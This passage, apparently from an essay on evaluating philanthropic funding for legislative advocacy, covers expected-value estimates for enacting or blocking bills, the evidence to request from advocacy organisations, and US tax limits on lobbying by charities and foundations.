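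If the bill passes, the organisation's expected contribution becomes 0.40 clauses, at $3.75 million per clause. If it fails, the organisation has contributed no enacted clauses. The funder should not change its opinion of the organisation's skill by that much, because most of the difference comes from a vote that the organisation may not have affected.

Whether the grant was worthwhile depends on the value of the clause as well as the $15 million figure. If the funder would pay $45 million to have the clause in law, the expected benefit is three times the cost of the grant. If the funder would pay only $5 million, the expected benefit is a third of the cost.

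The calculation also omits anything else the grant paid for. The same staff may have stopped a harmful amendment or built relationships that will help with the next bill. A funder can estimate the value of these separately, but should not add a large sum for "relationships" to make a disappointing result look better.

It also omits harm. Suppose the clause annoys some supporters and cuts the bill's chance of passage from 25% to 22%. The organisation then adds 0.088 enacted clauses instead of 0.10. The clause would have appeared 60% of the time without the organisation, so the organisation lowers the bill's overall chance of passage by 1.2 percentage points. If the rest of the bill is worth ten times as much as the clause, this loss is equivalent to 0.12 clauses, which is more than the 0.088 gained, so the organisation would have made the expected outcome worse.

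### Different evidence for different organisations

A funder assessing a new organisation can ask whether any officials have requested its help, not just whether they agreed to a second meeting, and what the organisation changed after its first plan failed. Specialists can judge its draft clauses without knowing who wrote them. Its early forecasts are also worth keeping, though there will be too few to score for a while.

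An established organisation should provide a list of every campaign it has run over several years, including the failures. Without the failures, a funder cannot tell whether three successes came from four attempts or forty. The funder can then trace one success and one failure in detail, and should choose both cases itself. It should also check whether the organisation kept its access and changed its tactics when governments changed.

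When an organisation works to block a harmful bill, the most important estimate is how likely the bill was to pass without that work. If the chance was 4%, the organisation can claim credit for reducing it by at most four percentage points. If an organisation spent $1.5 million and cut the chance from 10% to 5%, it prevented 0.05 bills in expectation, or one bill per $30 million. The estimate has to be made before the bill fails, because a failed bill looks in hindsight as if it was never a threat.

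The Tennessee bill that Whitehurst and colleagues studied shows how hard it is to assign credit for blocking legislation. The bill would have given some pupils vouchers for private schools. The governor withdrew it in 2013 when others tried to expand it. In 2014 the Senate passed it by 21 votes to 10, but its House sponsor withdrew it because it lacked support in a committee. The teachers' union and the school boards' association had opposed the bill and got the outcome they wanted, but its supporters also disagreed about how many pupils it should cover. An evaluator would need to know which committee members refused to support the bill, when they decided, and whether they objected to vouchers or only to that version.

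### What US tax law allows

American funders also face legal limits on paying for lobbying. Huttner and colleagues note that public charities can try to influence legislation but private foundations cannot. The law also caps lobbying by public charities. Under one optional test, a charity that spends $1.5 million a year on its work may use up to $225,000 of that for lobbying. A foundation can still give a public charity general support, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying.

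Groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby without that limit, but donors cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that this tax treatment was one reason money for such groups was scarce, and that it therefore set an "especially high bar" for them.

The tax limits on lobbying affect what a funder can put in writing. A grant agreement that names a clause and a bill could look like payment for lobbying, so a foundation should get legal advice before using the first step of the assessment. Foundations have more freedom with agency rules, because the limits cover legislation and generally do not apply to comments on a proposed regulation.
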